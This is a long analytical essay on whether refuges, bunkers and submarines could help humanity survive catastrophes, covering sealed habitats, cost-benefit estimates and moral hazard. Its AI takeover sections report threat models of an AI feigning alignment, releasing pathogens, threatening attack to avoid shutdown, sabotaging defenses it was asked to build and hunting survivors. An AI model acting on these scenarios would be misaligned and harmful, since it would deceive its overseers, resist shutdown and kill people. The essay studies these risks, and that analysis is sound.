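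Violence can also destroy a small group long before inbreeding does. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship Bounty settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific with six Polynesian men and about a dozen women. Ten years later only one of the men was alive, mostly because of murders, but the colony survived through the women and children.

A refuge needs more people to preserve skills than to preserve genetic diversity. Suppose a refuge needs 20 essential skills and each person has a 10% chance of dying in the first ten years. If only one person has each skill, the chance of keeping all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With two people for each skill, it rises to 82%. Those people also need time to teach, which they won't have if everyone spends all day growing food.

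Modern tools require a far larger population, because factories depend on mines, chemicals and other factories. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* estimates that a growing settlement of 1,000 people in space would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident every year. Survivors on Earth would need much less, because they could breathe the air and scavenge in empty cities, but scavenged machines wear out too. Turchin and Green think New Zealand, with around five million people, could keep its technology at roughly a mid-twentieth-century level, but a refuge of a few hundred people would have to start with much simpler technology.

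### Experience with sealed habitats

Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in the Arizona desert, is the closest anyone has come to testing a self-sufficient refuge. It covered 1.3 hectares and cost about $150 million. Four men and four women entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years. They grew about four-fifths of their food and lost a lot of weight.

The crew's worst problem was the loss of oxygen. Microbes in the rich soil used it up, and the building's concrete absorbed carbon dioxide that the plants would otherwise have turned back into oxygen. Oxygen levels fell from 21% to about 14%, equivalent to being at an altitude of 4,000 meters, and after 16 months the managers had to pump more in. Most of the pollinating insects died out. The crew split into two hostile groups of four, though they kept working together. A second crew of seven left after six months, during a fight over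 who ran the project.

So even at $19 million per person, and with electricity from outside, the project could not keep eight people alive for two years without other help. The designers had made the task harder by including a rainforest and a small ocean. A refuge with stored food and machines to clean the air would be simpler, and navies have long experience with both.

The British submarine HMS Warspite stayed under water for 111 days in 1982 and 1983, and the USS Pennsylvania finished a 140-day patrol in 2014. Some British patrols in the 2020s have lasted more than 200 days, and newspapers reported that one crew ran short of food. Turchin and Green's figure of three months for the longest known dive is too low. A submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water, so food usually limits how long a patrol can last. But these crews are carefully chosen adults who know when they are going home,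 and a dockyard repairs the boat after each patrol.

About 40 people spend each winter at the American station at the South Pole, where planes can't normally land for eight months or more. In 1999 the station's only doctor found a lump in her breast and treated herself with airdropped drugs until a plane could evacuate her. At the Soviet Union's Vostok station in 1982, a fire killed a mechanic and destroyed the power plant at the start of winter. The other 20 men survived the winter with improvised stoves and an old generator. Psychologists have found that around one in 20 people who winter in Antarctica develops a diagnosable psychiatric disorder, even though the programs screen them first.

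A refuge also needs spare capacity to catch up after a breakdown. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives the example of a wastewater plant that doesn't run for ten days in every 35. It has 25 days to do 35 days' work, so it must be able to handle 1.4 times the normal flow. If it can't, a bigger tank would only delay the overflow.

People have managed six months to a year in isolation with stored food, but nobody has come close to decades. The International Space Station has had people on board for more than 25 years, but crews usually change about every six months, and cargo spacecraft bring them food and spare parts.

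### Beckstead's critique

Several groups of people already have some of a refuge's advantages, so a new refuge has to offer something they all lack. Beckstead begins with these groups. In 2014 the US Navy had 59 nuclear submarines, typically with crews of more than 100. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology. One company claimed that 10,000 people had access to its private shelters, and governments have their own bunkers.

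He then goes through the proposed catastrophes and quickly rules out overkill ones such as a hostile AI. Earthquakes are too small to matter, whatever Hanson's power law predicts, because rock breaks before it can store the energy for one much above magnitude 9.6. Chile's 1960 earthquake was about that size and was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Climate change and nearby supernovae could do damage that outlasts any refuge.

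The case for a refuge would be strongest if its residents were the only people to survive a short period of destruction. Beckstead finds only two scenarios that might fit. One is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread radioactive cobalt with a half-life of 5.26 years. After a year, when most shelters would have run out of food, 88% of the radioactivity would remain. But there is no public record of anyone building one, and the cobalt would probably not spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

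The other candidate is a pandemic designed to kill everyone. Beckstead doubts that a refuge's residents would be the only survivors, because an attacker would need to make a special effort to infect isolated peoples. But the residents might be the only survivors able to rebuild an advanced civilization, if that depends on cultural habits that are rare in history.

In a worldwide famine, a refuge's stores would be tiny compared with the grain, livestock and fish that remained. Its advantage would be secrecy. The remaining food might keep some people alive but not everyone, and fighting over it or sharing it could use it up before the next harvest. A hidden refuge could avoid both, but so could an armed group that seized a grain elevator and refused to share.

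After a social collapse, too, most of the surviving farmers, tools and food would be outside refuges. But the survivors would be scattered, while a refuge could have all three in one place, with people who had practiced working together. Beckstead considers isolation and coordination the most promising reasons to build one. Even so, he guesses that money for biosecurity, nuclear security or ways of producing food in a crisis would do more good. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) reports that this persuaded GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had funded an early version of his research and later hired him.

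The critique argues convincingly that a refuge would rarely hold the only survivors, but it is weaker on the backups that already exist. Submarine crews are mostly men with a few months' food, and they would have to return to port while a long pandemic was still spreading. Uncontacted peoples have little resistance to common diseases. Beckstead also considers only one catastrophe at a time, since several independent ones would be very unlikely to happen at once, but an attacker, human or AI, could launch several together.

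### Replies and the 2022 working group

Turchin and Green answer that very large catastrophes are much rarer than merely large ones. As a rough guide, they use asteroids: those about 10 kilometers across are 30 times rarer than those about 1 kilometer across, and those about 100 kilometers across are 30 times rarer again. If a refuge is useful only for the middle size, about 97% of impacts are too small to need one, 3% are the right size and 0.1% are too large for one to help. So a refuge would usually be useful when an impact is bad enough to threaten extinction. This reply is fair for asteroids but doesn't apply to hostile AI, which Turchin and Green count as always too destructive for a refuge to help.

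In April 2022, a working group of three people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, called for help in building refuges. They thought refuges could be an unusually effective defense against a wide range of "non-agentic" threats, meaning those that don't search for people, such as a virus or a nuclear winter. This focus answers part of Beckstead's critique because it sets aside hostile AI, which he called overkill, in favor of dangers that walls and filters can stop. It does not show that the residents would be the only survivors.

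The group had a provisional plan, thought funders might be interested and was looking for people to lead the project. *Refuges*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum that collects writing on the subject, lists a weekend meeting on shelters that August and an October report on it. The next month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation had been a major funder of such projects, went bankrupt. There is no sign that the group ever built a refuge, and nobody seems to have published an account of how the effort ended.

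Interest has since moved toward smaller and cheaper shelters. A December 2024 post on the forum's list estimates that materials for a shelter against mirror bacteria might cost as little as $10,000 per person. Snyder-Beattie's plan likewise relies on masks and clean rooms in ordinary buildings. This change seems sensible, since masks and clean rooms would also protect people in a less extreme pandemic.

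### What a unit of risk reduction costs

A refuge can cost a lot per life saved and still, perhaps, be a cheap way to reduce the risk of extinction. One example is Turchin and Green's converted submarine, which would cost about $1 billion. They estimate a 1% to 10% chance, depending on the event, that submarine refuges would let humanity survive a catastrophe. The calculation here uses 5% and assumes the submarine stays in service for 15 years.

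The estimate also depends on the chance of a suitable catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk that an engineered pandemic permanently destroys humanity's potential at 3% over a century, a figure that Shulman and Thornley also use in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* That is 0.46% over 15 years. Multiplying this by the 5% chance that the submarine would save humanity in such a catastrophe gives 0.00023, or about one in 4,400.

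With 155 people on board, the expected number of lives saved is 0.035, at a cost of about $28 billion each. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million, so the submarine fails an ordinary cost-benefit test by a factor of more than 2,000. But if a rebuilt civilization lasted 1,000 years, with eight billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, it would include 100 billion future people, and the cost per expected future life would be about $44.

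The estimate of extinction risk affects the result more than any other input. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave a median estimate of a 0.01% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. With their figure, the submarine's chance of saving humanity drops to about one in a million, and the cost per future person rises from $44 to about $10,000. Ord's estimate is higher partly because it also counts permanent collapse. Switching between these risk estimates changes the result more than 200-fold, compared with tenfold for changing the chance of success from 1% to 10%.

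More research may not narrow the gap much. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, finds that extinction would require events that have been extremely improbable in the past or have never happened. Humans have never gone extinct, so researchers can't calculate the frequency from past cases.

The money for a refuge could also be spent on other protection. Two converted submarines would cost $2 billion, the same as respirators for 40 million essential workers. By the estimate above, the submarines would save civilization in at most about a tenth of the pandemics that would otherwise end it. If the respirators also saved it in a tenth, they would be a much better purchase, because they would save a great many people alive today as well.

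### Who would pay for a refuge

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify most spending on catastrophe prevention without giving any special weight to future generations. They propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the government's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

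About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgment. With the same cautious assumptions, the measures would not pay for themselves if they reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic.

Refuges don't pass this test, because they would save very few of the people who pay for them. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods," which do little for people now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They don't want governments to impose the cost on citizens who put little value on future generations. A policy that treated the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify huge underground colonies at the expense of pensions and medical care, and voters would remove any government that tried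 it.

Instead, they would count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, as cost-benefit analysis ordinarily does. The US Department of Justice has already included what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, enough for one converted submarine annually if Turchin and Green's price is right.

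It is uncertain whether people would pay even that. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. But respondents did not have to spend any money to give that answer. It would be easier to ask people to fund putting seeds, tools and more women on submarines that will be at sea anyway. Even at the top of Turchin and Green's range, this would cost each American about 30 cents.

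## Takeover by a hostile AI

An AI system that had taken control could search for people sheltering in submarines, on islands or in bunkers, unlike the hazards these refuges protect against. Beckstead groups runaway AI with an alien invasion because such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors.

Hiding a refuge is hard. Each occupant gives off about 100 watts of heat, generators, pumps and lamps add much more, and all of it has to leave the refuge. Companies keep records of who bought steel, filters and a year's food. Even without such clues, an opponent could search all the land on Earth, about 149 million square kilometers. If one drone can inspect 10 square kilometers a day, a million drones can cover all of it in 15 days and then start again. If each monthly search had only a 5% chance of finding a given refuge, fewer than one refuge in 20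 would still be hidden after five years.

The AI might not need drones. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests it could order one part of the population to kill another, as governments have done in past genocides.

This argument is convincing if the AI wants every survivor dead and has the machines to find them. Neither is certain.

### The people in bunkers in AI 2027

The best-known account of how a takeover might end is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. An American company trains an AI that only pretends to share the company's goals, and by the end of 2027 people no longer have a realistic chance of stopping it. The AI advises governments and directs human workers as they build robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen diseases that spread without symptoms,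 waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few people left, including those in bunkers and on submarines.

Most bunker owners in this story would already have been infected, because they would have had little reason to seal themselves in while most diseases had cures and the stock market was soaring.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario's leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put filters, sensors and germ-killing lamps in people's buildings. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune systems by a factor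 of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. That could stop even measles from spreading, since a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune.

Buterin admits that the defenses he proposes would not stop mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that either could give the AI a quick, clean victory. His plan also requires that local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, that the AI cannot hack all their defenses at once, and that it does not persuade people that they need no defenses.

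Kokotajlo replied in a discussion thread, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), that the AI systems planning the attack would also be the ones building the defenses. They could appear to work on defense while neglecting the projects that mattered. Tom Davidson, another researcher, suggested asking human experts to list the 50 best projects themselves and checking what the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted that people who already trusted the AI would treat a gap in its list as proof of betrayal. But he conceded that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the AI 2027 scenario, and that slower AI progress would leave more time to build defenses.

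Buterin's reply works if at least one capable AI is on people's side. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the race between companies now looks closer than the scenario assumed. A closer race makes a capable rival AI more likely, but several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humans and divide the gains. Either way, Buterin wants to protect the ordinary buildings where most people live and work, so his argument gives little support for private bunkers.

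### What the AI wants from people

Lifland now thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone after a takeover. Many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, gives a lower figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if misaligned AI took over, extinction would be about 25% likely and about half of the people now alive would die on average. He attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial growth, about 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to an AI that actively wants people dead. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so expected deaths come to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51%. Greenblatt calls the notes very speculative, but they usefully separate causes of death that a refuge would affect differently.

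An AI with no robots of its own needs people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. In AI 2027, the AI waits more than two years before attacking, mainly to build industry that can run without humans. Until then it has a strong reason to keep most people alive, so a refuge has little to protect them from. The AI might still use disease to force people to work for it. Lifland describes another scenario in which it releases a pathogen and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help. A country with good masks and clean air could hold out longer, and so could a few families in bunkers, though the AI would not need the families' help.

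An indifferent AI that no longer needs people could kill them as a side effect of its industry. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy. Suppose the robot economy starts at that level and doubles every year, roughly the pace in AI 2027, using nuclear power rather than sunlight. After a little over nine years, it would give off a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, enough to warm the surface by 6 or 7°C. The next doubling would roughly double the warming. A bunker with five years of food would only postpone its occupants' deaths, because they would have no livable surface to return to. To survive longer, they would need a refuge that never depended on the surface and that the AI's machines left alone.

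An AI might also kill people to stop them from fighting back. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that it would have little reason to leave clever enemies behind. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people during a takeover, because it would have more trouble winning otherwise. If industrial growth does not kill everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people.

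A private refuge could save some of those people even if the takeover succeeds. An AI trying to break armies and governments has little reason to use a missile on a family in an ordinary cellar. If the family sheltered through the epidemic and the AI had no later reason to kill them, they could survive under its rule. A government command bunker would be among the first targets, and a private compound with armed guards might look more threatening than a house with a good air filter.

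The AI might also care slightly about people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to do this, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that people survive the industrial growth. The AI might build them a shelter while it boiled the oceans, or they might live in Antarctica, as Lifland suggests. Their own bunkers would matter very little, because the AI would decide whether they had food and power.

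A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%, arguing that any training good enough to make it care would probably have prevented the takeover. Greenblatt's reasoning about how little the AI would have to give up also has a gap. A billionth of everything within reach could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that always wanted more would give that up only if it valued people more than whatever it could do with a galaxy. Nobody has evidence that could settle this, so the 70% estimate deserves little confidence.

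A takeover attempt might also fail. Greenblatt notes that failed attempts could kill many people too, especially if there were many rogue systems. If engineers shut down an AI after it had released a pathogen or crashed the power grid, people would face an ordinary disaster, with no hostile AI still attacking them. Masks, clean air, stored food, manual switches and well-stocked bunkers would all help. Survivors might have to restore services without the computers the AI had broken into. The possibility of failure is the best reason to expect refuges to help after an attempted takeover, and it doesn't depend on an AI's goodwill.

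### How hard it is to kill everyone

Vermeer's team at RAND began with the hypothesis that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat in any scenario, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team ended up less sure. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The gases would last for hundreds or thousands of years, far longer than any refuge's stores.

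The team concluded that the AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and hide its plans for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without people.

According to Vermeer, a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An attacker would have to kill 99.99995% of people to reduce the population from 8.2 billion to below 4,000. Forecasters who consider extinction unlikely often also argue that a disaster would have to reach remote islands, polar stations and isolated tribes to cause it. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records and about 3% among AI specialists.

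In a later project, worried and skeptical forecasters spent weeks discussing the risk that AI would end humanity or permanently wreck civilization by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The project and the earlier tournament both took place before the rapid AI progress of 2025 and 2026. The tournament's forecasters gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it that July. This is a reason to distrust their forecasts of AI progress, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about how hard it is to kill everyone.

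The argument that isolated people would survive is strong for a single disaster such as a pandemic. A virus is least likely to reach the last few thousand people, because they have the least contact with everyone else. The argument is much weaker for an AI that can keep attacking, since machines can travel to a remote island even if it has no visitors. Low estimates of extinction risk therefore mostly depend on the AI being stopped, running out of power or abandoning the attack before it kills everyone.

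### Making a biological attack less useful

The strongest case for civil defense against a hostile AI is that it might prevent an attack. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that an AI might gamble on devastating humanity with biological weapons and rebuilding from what was left. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that an AI might avoid being shut down just by threatening this. If most people could survive the disease, both the attack and the threat would be less useful to the AI. Snyder-Beattie calls this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to work. The usual alternative is to threaten punishment, but it is hard to say what would punish an AI with copies of itself on many servers.

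Suppose an AI thinks it has a 60% chance of gaining control if it behaves well and waits, and that people will shut it down if it attacks and fails. Attacking makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60%. If an attack would succeed 80% of the time against an unprotected population and 30% of the time against a protected one, protecting people makes waiting the better choice for the AI.

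The example also shows that this achieves little alone. The AI still has a 60% chance of taking over, so people have only gained time to discover what it is doing, and they need to use that time. An AI that expects to be shut down tomorrow has almost nothing to lose and might attack even with a 30% chance of success. An AI might also switch to drones or a cyberattack, which masks don't protect against.

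This kind of deterrence requires protecting most of the population. A president deciding whether to switch off an AI that threatens a pandemic has to consider 340 million Americans. Spending $2 billion on 16,000 places in large steel bunkers would protect about 0.005% of them, leaving the president under almost the same pressure to give in. A few bunkers might stop a disease from killing everyone, but an AI could take control without doing that. A mask for every American would cost $3.4 billion at the $10 each that Snyder-Beattie hopes to reach, and he thinks a donor could cover Norway for about $50 million.

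The AI also has to know about the protection, because a secret stockpile can't deter it. This differs from a private bunker, which benefits from secrecy. Simple equipment is safer too, because a rubber mask has no software to hack. An AI could still disrupt deliveries or persuade people that the masks were unnecessary, so it would be best to hand them out before any crisis. Buterin similarly argues that defenses can deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose, even if they don't guarantee a human victory, as long as they make partial failure likely enough.

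### Whether survivors could take back control

Survivors would have a real chance if the AI attacked before it had its own industry. With most workers dead, large power stations would stop within days or weeks. Solar panels could keep some data centers running, but the chips in them would wear out. Meta's published figures for one large cluster in 2024 imply that roughly 9% of its chips would fail each year. At that rate, half would be gone after about seven years if nobody replaced them. People in a refuge might outlast much of the machinery and could then disconnect the rest by hand.

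Submarines could matter here because of their missiles rather than their supplies. A few companies own most of the computing power suitable for advanced AI, so a surviving crew could destroy much of it if they knew where it was and believed they had the authority to fire. An AI that understood this would try to find the submarines first. Nuclear strikes would also kill people living nearby and miss any copies of the AI elsewhere.

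Once the AI has robots that can build more robots, people would have almost no chance of regaining control. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, scattered around the world and probably unable to communicate safely. AI 2027 describes factories that make more robots than that in a month. Any group that organized resistance would also give the AI a reason to look for it.

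These survivors would live on, permanently disempowered. That is far better for them than death, but a refuge built to give humanity a future of its own would have failed.

### When people use AI to seize power

If people used AI to seize power, a refuge would matter mainly to opponents, journalists and members of groups the regime hated. Beckstead leaves totalitarian government out of his analysis, partly because he thinks refuges could do little about it.

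Hiding can save individuals. About 28,000 Jews went into hiding in the German-occupied Netherlands, and roughly 16,000 of them survived. They depended far more on neighbors who brought food and kept quiet than on thick walls, and many of those who died did so because someone betrayed them. Modern surveillance would make it harder to buy food for people who do not officially exist. The Dutch survivors could come out of hiding because Allied armies defeated Germany. If one regime controlled the most powerful AI in the world, there might be no army able to defeat it.

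If the regime controlled only one country, leaving would be better than hiding, and a second passport would be more useful than a bunker. Exiles can speak freely, organize and support people at home, which they could not do from a bunker.

A secure site could matter more during the coup itself. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Erdoğan called his supporters into the streets in a video call that a television presenter showed on air. A legitimate government that survives and can reach the public may persuade officials and soldiers to refuse the plotters' orders. AI would weaken this defense by replacing the soldiers, and the plotters could fake the leader's voice or cut off the broadcast. Even so, a protected transmitter and a way to verify who is speaking would cost little compared with a bunker for hundreds of officials.

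Preventing anyone from gaining enough power to take over is likely to protect more people than any refuge, because it would also help those who could never afford one. Lifland thinks a seizure of power would be less likely if several AI companies had similar strength and could check one another, though a government that favored one of them could undo this. Buterin wants local police and security services to avoid depending on a single supplier.

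### Estimates from late 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned in a Toronto lecture of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano meant a world in which AI systems are in control and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterward if humans could not keep their environment habitable.

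Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within one year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He put the chance within three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). A constant risk of 10% a year would give only a 27% chance over three years, so his estimates imply a risk of about 25% in each of the second and third years without such steps. He also gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

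Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September that current risks were low but that there was at least a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). This estimate is higher relative to Christiano's than it may seem, because a takeover need not kill everyone. If Greenblatt is right that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, a 10% chance of extinction implies a 40% chance of takeover.

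Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a longtime skeptic of such warnings, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports his view along with risk estimates of 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, and Hinton says that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess." There is still good reason to take the risk seriously when so many informed people put it at 10% or more, but their estimates vary much too widely to support a precise figure.

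Christiano advises AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. An AI executive who finds his estimate plausible could probably protect their family better by following that advice than by building any bunker.

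## Do refuges make people take greater risks?

Building a bunker might make an AI executive less careful at work. Someone who expects to survive a disaster has less reason to prevent it, and if they take bigger risks, people without a refuge bear most of the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Researchers who study drivers and cyclists call it risk compensation, taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected.

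### A model of the decision to deploy

Suppose a developer gains G by deploying an AI system and loses L if the system causes a catastrophe, which has probability p. Deployment pays when G is greater than p × L, or when p is below G/L. If a refuge removes a share s of the developer's loss, deployment pays when

p < G / ((1 − s) × L)

With G at 1 and L at 20, a developer without a refuge deploys if the risk is below 5%. A refuge that removes half the loss raises this limit to 10%, and one that removes nine-tenths raises it to 50%. The refuge affects the decision only when the risk falls between the old limit and the new one. A developer who puts the risk at 2% deploys with or without a refuge, and one who puts it at 60% does not deploy even with the better refuge.

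The developer's decision depends on how much they believe the refuge would save, so even an excellent bunker won't affect it if they don't trust the bunker. Suppose the risk is 8% and the developer wrongly thinks that a useless bunker would halve the loss. They expect a gain of 1 − 0.08 × 10, or 0.2, so they deploy. Their true expected result is 1 − 0.08 × 20, a loss of 0.6. A bunker that protects nobody can therefore still make a catastrophe more likely.

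Refuges are only part of the problem. Suppose that everyone else would together gain 9 from the system and lose 980 in the catastrophe. Including the developer's own gains and losses, deployment is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10/1,000, or 1%. The developer would accept up to 5% even without a refuge, because other people bear nearly all of the loss, and the refuge widens this gap.

### Smaller losses and less likely ones

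In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of dealing with a danger. Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, and self-protection reduces its probability. A bunker is self-insurance, while testing an AI system before release is self-protection. Self-insurance can reduce the value of self-protection. In the example, safety tests that cut the risk by one percentage point are worth 0.2 to a developer without a refuge, but only 0.1 to one who expects a refuge to halve the loss.

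Ordinary insurance doesn't have to discourage care if the insurer can see what precautions a customer takes and charges a fair price. The blog Healthcare Economist gives that price as p/(1 − p) for each dollar of cover, where p is the probability of a loss. A customer who cuts the risk from 10% to 5% then pays about 5 cents per dollar instead of 11. Moral hazard arises when the insurer can't observe the precautions. A bunker creates the same problem because it costs the same however recklessly its owner behaves.

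### Safer cars and riskier driving

The best-known evidence comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required manufacturers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that deaths did not fall, and concluded that drivers had probably begun to take more risks. In his account, which closely resembles the complaint about bunkers, the rules saved people inside cars, but more pedestrians and other people outside them died.

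Peltzman has since called the study "a primitive piece of work." He told Chicago Booth's magazine that his critics accept the theory and argue about the size of the effect (Peltzman and Strong, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). Most later studies that looked for an effect found one, according to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), but they used national or state totals, which can reflect many other changes. The effect was often much smaller than Peltzman's. For example, *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that the benefits of better engineering far outweighed the effect of riskier driving.

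Seat belt laws provide a cleaner test because American states introduced them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government claimed, with no significant sign of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9%. Much more reckless driving should have killed more pedestrians and cyclists, but the main estimates show no increase in their deaths. Some alternative estimates, which give more weight to populous states, do show an increase after states strengthened an existing law, so a small effect is still possible.

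Researchers still disagree about risk compensation. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, note that studies of crashes estimate that seat belts prevent 40 to 60% of deaths, while studies of whole states estimate about 10%. They think the crash studies are wrong because they ignore changes in driving and leave out everyone who avoided a crash. But some of the gap probably exists simply because a seat belt law changes what only some drivers do. If a law raises belt use from 50% to 70%, and a belt halves the risk of death, deaths fall by about 13% even if everyone drives as before. A measured fall of 5 to 9% is therefore consistent with some risk compensation, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

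Racing drivers seem to respond more strongly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The response was larger when the analysis was limited to the chance of dying once an accident had happened, which is the kind of risk a refuge reduces. Racing drivers may also be a better comparison for AI companies than commuters, because racing drivers and AI companies can both gain a great deal by going slightly faster than their rivals.

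Protection may make people take more risks even when it is irrelevant to those risks. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave volunteers either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap to wear and told them that it held an eye tracker. The volunteers in helmets took more risks in a laboratory test, although there was nothing for a helmet to protect them from. If this result applies to bunkers, owners might take more risks with dangers that a bunker can't protect them from, such as an AI takeover. But one laboratory experiment is weak evidence for that, and studies of real cyclists have had mixed results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women didn't.

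Risk compensation therefore seems to be real in some settings but usually smaller than the benefit of the protection. All of this evidence comes from risks that people face often. Drivers soon learn how their brakes behave, but the owner of a refuge may not find out how well it works until a catastrophe, so a mistaken belief about it could last for decades.

### Civil defense and the willingness to fight

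During the Cold War, opponents of civil defense made the same argument about whole countries. They feared that a government with good shelters would put less effort into diplomacy and might even consider striking first. Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply Ehrlich and Becker's terms to national security in *National Adversity*. In those terms, public shelters are a country's self-insurance against war, and diplomacy is a form of self-protection.

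Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wanted civil defense partly because it would make war easier to contemplate. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguished deterring an attack on the United States from deterring other extreme provocations, such as an attack on Western Europe. Missiles that could survive a first strike might be enough to deter a direct attack. But to protect Europe, an American president had to threaten to start a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union would not believe the threat if retaliation would destroy the United States. Kahn wrote that a country in that position had in effect signed a nonaggression treaty with "almost 200,000,000 American hostages" to guarantee it.

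According to The Harvard Crimson, Kahn argued that the United States would bargain better if it could evacuate its cities, protect its missiles and credibly threaten to strike first, though the threat was "for bargaining reasons only." He also wanted protection in case a war began by accident, a reason that doesn't depend on threatening anyone.

Kahn and the opponents therefore largely agreed that protection would make a leader more willing to risk war. Kahn saw this as an advantage, because an enemy who believed the threat might back down. The opponents replied that the enemy might instead take an evacuation as a sign that an attack was coming and strike first. Even defensive measures can alarm a rival. Thucydides describes how the Athenians hid from Sparta that they were rebuilding their city walls after the Persian wars.

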